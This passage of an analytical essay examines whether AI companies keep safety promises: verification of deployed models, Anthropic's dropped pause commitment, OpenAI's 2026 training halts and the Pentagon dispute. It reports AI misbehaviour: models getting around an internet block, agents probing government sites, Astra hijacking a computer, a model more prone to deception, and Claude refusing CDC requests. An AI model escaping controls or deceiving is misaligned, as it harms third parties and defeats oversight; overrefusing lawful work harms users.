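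By then the unit had probably moved the recordings. The Guardian's follow-up, published in the Irish Examiner as *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, reports that the unit held as much as 8,000 terabytes of intercepted calls in the Netherlands and appears to have moved them out of the country within days of the August story. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not respond to the newspaper. The surveillance may therefore have continued elsewhere even though Microsoft enforced its rule.

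The earlier review's failure to find anything is uncomfortable, because Microsoft presumably had the same bills and many of the same emails in May. It lacked a precise allegation to compare them with, and Smith thanked the Guardian for reporting based partly on sources who had information Microsoft could not access. Some of Microsoft's own people may have known more than they passed on. The Decoder relays Israeli press reports that Microsoft also investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems, and that the head of the subsidiary left in 2026. Microsoft doesn't mention this in its final summary, but it promises stricter reviews before national security contracts and a way for staff to report misuse anonymously, which seems the right lesson from a case that insiders brought to light.

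### Proving which model and which filter ran

Better technology could let a provider prove some of what it now only asserts. The provider would publish digital fingerprints of the model's weights, the misuse filter and the program that runs them, ideally after an outside assessor had examined all three. The chips would load this software in a trusted execution environment and sign a record of what they had loaded. A customer's computer would compare the record with the published fingerprints before sending a request. The signature could also cover each answer, which would expose a reseller who swapped in a cheaper model.

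The fingerprints have to cover settings as well as code. At Anthropic, one setting disabled both the filter and the logging for the contractors, and a signature on the program alone would have been the same with the setting on or off. Someone who wants the filter gone won't complain that the signature is missing, so an auditor would need to confirm that the provider answers no requests without the filter, which means accounting for everything its chips do.

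A verifier could also rerun a random sample of requests through the declared model and compare the results with the original answers. The provider would keep an encrypted log of requests, answers and any random numbers the model used. The reruns would take little computation. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so repeating a 1,000-token exchange with a 500-billion-parameter model takes 10¹⁵ operations, or 2.5 seconds on a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. If the provider used a different model for 1% of answers, 300 reruns would have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them and would take about 12 minutes on a single chip. The main costs would be the secure facility, the stored logs and the engineering needed to make honest reruns match exactly.

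In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expected that basic technology for proving that the model in service is the one that was tested would arrive soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a determined state. In April 2025 the technology was still limited to single chips. This ruled out the largest models, because a model with 500 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, more than a single chip could hold at the time.

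With the guarantee processor proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a developer could encrypt a model so that it ran only on approved devices and only with its safeguards switched on. The customer could use the model privately, and the developer would know that nobody could copy the weights or remove the safeguards. A government that refuses to send its secrets to a company's servers could then use the model without the developer handing over an unprotected copy. The processor is still only a design, and it would not stop a customer from doing something harmful that the safeguards allow.

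Scale also limits what outsiders can check. Baker and colleagues restrict their methods to uses of thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. The methods could show how a company serves a model to millions of people, but they would not detect someone running an open-weight model on a few machines in an office.

### Does better checking mean more surveillance?

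The privacy objection is that a company can only learn more about how people use AI by watching them more closely. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' plans. In the example of 100 million conversations, the filter flags about 100,000 harmless ones every day, and somebody may read them. Identity checks link those conversations to a named person. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that consumer privacy advocates worry about AI companies collecting identity data from millions of users as a condition of access.

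Records kept for safety can serve other purposes. According to an Anthropic report on government requests, American authorities can use national security law to demand the content of conversations and a user's identity. The company received between 0 and 99 such demands in 2024, so there may have been none. The number could grow if every provider kept a searchable record of who asked what.

Anthropic says it collects the minimum it needs, uses verification data only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations, and does not train models on that data. Persona keeps the documents, but Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, such as to review an appeal. These precautions are reasonable, but they are also more promises about use, and customers can check them no better than they can check whether the filters run.

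Checking how a model is used need not involve people reading conversations. An auditor and a provider could agree on a program that counts certain kinds of requests inside a trusted execution environment and releases only the totals. They would have to forbid counts for very small groups, since a total for one customer would reveal how that customer uses the model. The public could then learn how often the filter blocks questions about pathogens without learning who asked. Because the totals would not identify which user to stop, the company would still need to inspect some accounts. The auditor would also have to trust the classifier that does the counting.

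The Microsoft case complicates the objection because the privacy Microsoft protected belonged to an intelligence agency. The Palestinians whose calls were in the files were not Microsoft's customers, and Azure's privacy settings did not protect them. Refusing to read customers' content is still a good general rule, since a cloud company that searched its clients' files whenever a newspaper made an allegation would soon be dangerous itself. But privacy is a weaker argument against asking a large state customer to account for its use, or against checking its bills, than against reading private individuals' chats.

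Identity checks for a few dangerous capabilities seem easier to justify than logging everyone's conversations for years. They affect fewer people, and they help with what filters do worst, which is telling a security professional from a burglar who asks the same question. Supporters of stricter checks tend to overlook that some people who won't or can't show a passport will buy access from a reseller instead. As ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* points out, a reseller that relays requests can read every prompt.

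## Do promises to slow or stop development survive competition?

The best-known promise to pause AI development lasted less than two and a half years. Anthropic made it in September 2023, widened its exceptions in 2024 and dropped it in February 2026. But later in 2026, OpenAI twice halted training and cancelled a release, and Anthropic delayed training its next model, apparently without any assurance that a rival would do the same. These halts lasted weeks, and each company decided for itself when to resume.

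### The exceptions to Anthropic's pause commitment

In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 19 September 2023, Anthropic paired capability thresholds with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. It promised to pause if a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic says it defined the second and third levels in detail but deliberately left the later ones largely undefined, so it had promised to wait, if necessary, for safeguards it had not yet described.

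Williams and Freund of the research institute GovAI explain that the 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, of October 2024, let Anthropic loosen them if a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate. Normal competition could lead to this situation, whereas the ​original emergency would hardly ever arise.

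Anthropic adjusted other requirements as it came closer to having to meet them. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left out some basic methods for drawing out a model's full ability. It then doubled the permitted interval between evaluations from three months to six. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the range of thieves against whom third-level security had to protect a model's weights. The requirement had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic calls this revision minor, but made it in the same month that it first applied the third-level safeguards and had to meet the requirement.

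The threshold for automated research was even harder to apply. Under the old policy, once a model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish an "affirmative case" explaining how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but admitted that ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, it replaced the threshold with a higher one and stopped promising an affirmative case.

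### Why Anthropic dropped it, and what came instead

Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does. It says that if it paused while less careful companies carried on, it would fall behind them and lose its ability to do useful safety research.

Anthropic had also found its thresholds far vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models exist by the time such trials finish. Evidence this unclear gave other companies and governments little reason to act, and Anthropic adds that the political climate had turned against regulation.

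Some of the required safeguards may have been beyond any single company. Anthropic quotes RAND, a research organisation, which judges that its highest level of security, against the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". That judgement does not explain why Anthropic also turned the level below, which would protect model weights from theft by states, from a commitment into a recommendation for the whole industry.

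Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, explained the changes in a blog post that Williams and Freund summarise. He stresses how much effort the third-level protections took, says he does not expect sufficient regulation, and acknowledges that the biggest change is the move away from the implied promise to pause. Another reason for the rewrite was that Anthropic had a motive under the old policy to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, since declaring that it had would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. The February decision on Opus 4.6 shows how much room for judgement there was.

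Anthropic now makes a few promises that it says it will keep whatever its rivals do. The most concrete is to maintain at least third-level protections on models that cross its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Another is to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if it can do so at similar cost. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it does not treat as binding, and a Risk Report every three to six months. If Anthropic proceeds with a model partly because it adds little to existing danger, the report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors to the board.

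Anthropic then made three revisions by the end of May 2026. On 2 April it clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, but any company can do that, and the clarification doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing. It also reported that it had met two goals in its roadmap, by launching some ambitious security research projects and by completing an internal report on data retention. Both goals were to start or write something, so meeting them does little to show whether its models had become safer. On 29 April it gave the trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, and on 26 May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

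Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because admitting high risk in a report will cause less outcry than breaking a promise would. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the exception had made the promise conditional. They would rather a company say honestly what it will do than make a promise it won't keep. They still object that Anthropic mostly assesses itself, and that it could easily have promised more, such as a minimum number of safety staff.

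On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the dropped pause commitment. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the Center counted more than 1,000 within a week. Anthropic argues that stopping alone would only put someone worse in the lead, but whether that is right depends on how rivals would respond.

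### A game between two companies

A simple game shows the incentive. Two companies each choose whether to pause or continue. The numbers show how good each outcome is for each company, with Company A's first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Whatever B does, A does better by continuing. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each, although they would have gotten 3 each if both had paused.

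Detection can change this. Suppose both promise to pause, and a company that secretly continues is caught with probability *p*. Once it is caught, the rival resumes and both get 1. The cheater's average result is

4(1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 4 − 3*p*.

Keeping the promise yields 3 and cheating yields an average of 4 − 3*p*, where *p* is the chance of being caught, so cheating is worse if *p* is more than one third. For example, cheating yields 3.4 if the chance is 20% and 2.5 if it is 50%. A company could therefore rely on fairly poor monitoring, provided that it trusted its rival to pause in the first place. If each company expects the other to continue, both will still continue.

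Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and would weaken them only if its rivals did not adopt similar ones. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if others do or if it has a clear lead. In terms of the game, the old rule was roughly to pause until the rival continues, and the new one is to continue until the rival pauses. Two companies that both followed the old rule would stay paused, while two that followed the new one would never start pausing.

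The threshold of one third depends heavily on the invented payoffs. If continuing alone were worth 10, because the winner might gain a decisive lead, *p* would have to exceed seven ninths, or about 78%. The model also assumes that the rival catches a cheater before the cheater has gained anything. If the cheater enjoys a share *d* of the benefit of continuing alone before the rival finds out, cheating yields 4 − 3*p*(1 − *d*), and *p* must exceed

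1 / (3(1 − *d*)).

When detection comes halfway through, *p* must exceed two thirds. When it comes more than two thirds of the way through, even certain detection is not enough. This is a serious problem for promises about training, because a run can finish before any outsider confirms it took place.

Real companies also face several rivals, some in China, and any one of them could spoil an agreement among the rest. Companies may wrongly accuse one another of breaking a pause and abandon it when everyone was keeping it. The payoffs also leave out the harm that a dangerous model does to everyone else, which is the reason for wanting a pause.

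The assumption that a company always gains by continuing alone is also doubtful. If its model might break into other companies' systems and bring lawsuits or new laws, the company could do better by pausing, whatever its rival does. OpenAI faced a similar situation in the summer of 2026.

### What OpenAI paused in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, sorts dangerous abilities into levels. The highest level, Critical, requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which places a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The first is that the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help. The second is that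 it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing, had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the resulting slowdown as required by the framework. By then OpenAI had stopped some work because of the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and its *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, describe several separate halts.

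| Work | When OpenAI stopped it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Running frontier models in research clusters, where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | Limited code execution fairly soon, the rest case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | After the same incident | Two weeks later |
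| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held back for longer than two weeks | 28 August |
| Work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | 7 August | As each task met the new rules; many had not by 18 August |
| Some smaller experimental runs | During the same period | Still on hold on 1 September |

"Pause" therefore overstates what happened. OpenAI continued smaller training runs throughout, and neither post mentions a halt to pretraining. But the company did hold back some of its most important work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

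OpenAI says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar figure. It quantifies only the monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. OpenAI also adopted a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

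### How much of this could an outsider confirm?

Outsiders could confirm very little of it. OpenAI could have moved chips from one run to another, so even someone watching the data centre's electricity meter might not have noticed a pause. METR and Redwood Research had staff inside the company for part of this time, but they were there to test its monitors.

Rein and Kaufman's findings show why an outside check would have been useful. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that its earlier monitoring had concentrated on internal use and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Yet Rein and Kaufman had found its reinforcement learning runs unmonitored in July. The two accounts may refer to different runs or different kinds of monitoring, but someone who had read only OpenAI's account would have had a more favorable impression of its monitoring.

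OpenAI also judged for itself when it was safe to go on. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. In one test, Astra took over a computer through a well-defended browser when the browser opened a file. OpenAI still cleared the model for release because it judged that its safeguards made the risk of severe harm small enough. In a set of attempts to trick the models into forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

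These improvements are large and directly relevant to what had gone wrong. But OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what score was good enough, all while trying to catch up. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the company began releasing Astra on 3 September, initially to businesses, and said the model surpassed Anthropic's best.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while applying it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company began because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Anthropic rewrote its policy at a similar point, but it made its most demanding safeguards optional, whereas OpenAI says it is adding safeguards.

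The framework already contained an exception much like Anthropic's, which OpenAI added in April 2025. It said OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The duty to announce is valuable because outsiders would at least learn that OpenAI had used the exception. OpenAI did not invoke the exception to release Astra, and argued that the safeguards were good enough. That claim is more comfortable for a company to make than invoking the exception, and it is harder for outsiders to test.

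### A second halt and a cancelled release

Within a month of releasing Astra, OpenAI stopped training again. On 25 September it disclosed that over the summer its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company announced the halt hours later and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. It also expected to have to "hit pause" again.

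It is unclear how long this halt lasted. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which would mean the halt began on 20 September, five days before OpenAI announced it. If the halt began with the announcement, it lasted only six days. OpenAI waited until 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, to say that it had restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced systems. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* adds that OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access during frontier training.

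Radar Digital also reports that experimental models had got around a block on internet access through a flaw in the system that translates website names into addresses. In August OpenAI had written that it was starting to introduce controls under which no single compromise would let a model reach the internet without permission. Because these were only partly implemented, the flaw may have been in an older part of the system. Even so, a second halt so soon after the first suggests that OpenAI resumed training before finding all the important weaknesses.

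On 28 September, during the second halt, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company gave safety as the reason. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done badly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models, and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

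This is the clearest case of a company giving up something of commercial value, because OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and customers could see that it did not. They could not see the test results behind the decision or what OpenAI later did with the model internally. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company a fair bit of credit but objects that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. After cancelling one release based on its own tests, a company can still approve the next one the same way.

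### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic announced a slowdown of its own on 30 November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the paragraph, in which Amodei gives the main purposes as better security for the model's weights and better alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

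He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is a large share of a lead over an American rival. If Anthropic is three months ahead, it is half the lead. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a rival could use those weeks to cut the computing needed for a given model by nearly a fifth. Six weeks is a smaller share of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers, between an eighth and a quarter.

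Anthropic could also afford the delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, notes that the company had gone public on 19 November after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record.

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check the delay, because the company measures it from its own earlier plan. The public learned that the run had been planned for November only when Amodei said it had not started then. The delay will still be hard to check in January unless Anthropic shows what improved in the meantime. METR's team inside the company is better placed to judge, since it could compare the old schedule with the date the run actually begins.

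Anthropic is also adopting a more lasting rule on pace. It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). This slows the cycle of each model speeding up work on the next, and gives staff time to spot problems before they use the new model to help build its successor. People inside the company could easily audit the rule by checking logs for when researchers first used the model. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

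None of this restores the 2023 promise. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a condition that depends entirely on Anthropic's own judgment. His proposals for legislation are firmer and include blocking the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This is close to the rule that Anthropic removed from its own policy in February. Proposing it as law fits the argument that such a rule only makes sense if it binds everyone, and it answers Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic was not pushing hard enough for regulation.

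### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

A company can also promise to slow down indirectly, by reserving for safety some resources it would otherwise spend on making models more capable. In July 2023, OpenAI promised in *Introducing Superalignment* to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, were to lead a new team for this work.

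Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team never came close to receiving 20%.

The wording would have made even full compliance hard to judge. The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its computing power tripled every year, for example, a fifth of the 2023 total would be less than 1% of the total three years later. OpenAI published no yearly schedule or accounts and did not define which work counted. It could still argue that the four years run until July 2027 and that other teams' safety research counts toward the 20%. In August 2026 it reported that monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the computing it monitored,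 but that figure is unrelated to the earlier promise.

This promise was also easier to break than a promise to pause, because OpenAI could break it without announcing a change of policy. Managers only had to turn down requests for chips one at a time, probably with a reasonable excuse about an urgent product each time, and the public found out only after the team's leaders had left.

### Pressure from Washington

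American officials have pushed in different directions on slowing AI development. Condon reports that lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down in September 2026, while President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. That same week, he agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI's dangers and coordinate on safety.

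The White House accord of September 2026 fits that position, since neither it nor the deadlines that followed require anyone to delay a training run. The Pentagon has been tougher on individual products. According to Semafor, it affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos the day OpenAI began releasing Astra. A ban by one customer affects sales but doesn't stop Anthropic from developing the model.

The US government's reluctance to regulate also weakened the case for a company to stop on its own. Anthropic had hoped that governments would respond once models reached dangerous thresholds, and it cites their slowness as one reason for version 3.0. If regulators had been ready to hold every developer to the same rule, a company that paused would have had less to fear from its rivals. OpenAI attributed its slowdown to its framework and its own incidents, Anthropic said it had slowed voluntarily, and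 neither cited a government order.

### What distinguished the promises that held

Companies kept the promises whose conditions they could meet on their own. OpenAI could isolate its research systems, extend its monitoring and resume work within weeks. Anthropic built its third-level safeguards after long effort and has kept its commitment to them since 2025, although the filters were off for its contractors for nearly a year without its knowledge. Under its old pause commitment, however, Anthropic might have had to wait at the higher levels for security that no company could build alone, or for governments that showed no sign of acting. It withdrew the commitment before reaching that point.

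A concrete trigger also helped. It is hard to dispute that a model has crossed a cyber threshold when it has just broken out of a browser and taken over the computer, whereas Anthropic could not establish from its biology tests whether a threshold had been crossed. OpenAI had set its cyber threshold long before it had a model that could meet it, so in August it had to decide only whether Astra qualified and how to respond. By contrast, nobody ever had to say whether OpenAI was keeping its promise of computing power.

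Self-interest probably mattered more than either. OpenAI stopped work after its models had attacked another company, and again after its agents had misbehaved on government websites. Carrying on as before would have risked another public incident, so its slowdowns are weaker evidence that a company will keep a promise when the danger falls mainly on other people. Anthropic's delay is a better test in this respect because no incident forced it, but Anthropic had not promised to delay and has yet to show what the extra weeks achieved.

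Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic removed its pause commitment and that OpenAI did not sell GPT-6.1 Astra, but they must rely on the companies' own accounts for nearly everything about the halts in training. No company has yet faced the hardest case, which is staying paused for months while a rival that has not paused takes its customers. OpenAI came closest when it held back its largest training run while trying to regain ground from Anthropic, but it restarted that run on 28 August and began releasing Astra six days later.

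## Do limits on use survive pressure from governments and customers?

OpenAI and Google both withdrew limits on military use without any public threat from a government. Anthropic has kept two such limits despite threats, and the Pentagon excluded it from military contracts as a result. A company that refuses a customer usually loses only that customer's business, though a government can impose further losses. Losing one customer harms a company far less than stopping work while its rivals carry on.

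### Two limits that companies withdrew

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January the company published a shorter policy that still barred customers from using its services to harm people or develop weapons, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It added that some national security work fitted its mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it was helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to develop.

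The old wording was much easier to check. A contract with an army would have been good evidence of a breach, whereas now an outsider has to know what the army does with the model. In December 2024 OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve defences against drones. Under the new policy, OpenAI could argue that stopping a drone protects people.

Google set limits on the use of its AI after employees protested in 2018. Thousands signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google said it would not renew the contract, and in June it published a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

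On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Its new principles promise "appropriate human oversight" and other measures to keep its work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other things. Evidence that Google was building a weapon would no longer be enough to show that it had broken its word, because a critic would have to show that its oversight was not "appropriate", which Google could dispute.

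### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, sets out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. By January 2026 its usage policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose a target and fire without a human decision. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

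That autumn the two sides began discussing a new deployment, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts this wording with nothing added can no longer forbid a lawful use that it considers dangerous or wrong.

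Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Amodei called these threats "inherently contradictory", because one treated his company as a danger to national security and the other treated its product as essential.

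Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and said no company that did business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he made the designation formal under two laws. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, pointed out that the official letter was far narrower than Hegseth's announcement. It applied only where customers used Claude as a direct part of their contracts with the Pentagon.

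### The government's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, makes the argument more calmly. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters cannot remove Amodei as they can the officials who decide how to fight a war.

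This argument is strongest when an operation has already begun. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told the department in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. No commander could depend on that during an attack. However, Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its usage policy.

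The government also argues that a supplier able to alter its model is a security risk. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government did not rebut this evidence. Government lawyers then turned to updates, arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a later version.

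Judge Gregory Katsas found the worry about updates reasonable in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the ruling in Anthropic's other lawsuit. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he wrote that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber", so it has to accept new versions, and Anthropic decides how to train them. Katsas added that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The district court describes one such incident in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody accused the company of malice. Still, the incident shows that training can restrict a government customer in ways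 the contract does not.

Katsas also mentioned a dispute over an operation abroad. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about its use of Claude in the operation. Anthropic gave the court press reports that identify the contractor as Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the exchange, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he did not object to this use of Claude. A military planner could still reasonably wonder whether he would object to a later use.

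The problem with the security argument is that it applies to every supplier. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, and any of them could tamper with an update. The government conceded to Lin that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. According to the government, Anthropic was different because the Pentagon no longer trusted the company.

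### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is mainly about reliability. Amodei told Michael by email that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not yet reliable enough for this work, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the proposed limits came from how the models behave and were not an attempt to second-guess the Pentagon. This is a good answer to the argument about elected officials, because an elected minister's authority to decide when to use a weapon does not make the weapon more reliable, and the manufacturer may know more about how it fails.

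The objection to surveillance is also partly technical, since Anthropic feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it is mostly moral and political. Anthropic believes that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and it told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". The government's case is stronger here, because Congress can change surveillance law and Anthropic has no special authority to fill the gaps, but no company has to sell a product for a purpose it thinks is wrong.

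Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the government can simply not buy a model that does not meet its needs. This practical point may be the company's best. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government replied that ending its own contracts would not remove Claude from its contractors' products. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules can also deal with subcontractors, and that Michael had never raised the problem in his memo.

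### Two courts, two answers

Lin and the D.C. Circuit ruled a month apart and reached opposite results, partly because they applied different laws.

| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
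| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin held that Congress aimed the first law at covert acts, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic. Lin blocked that order, along with the designation and Trump's ban, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

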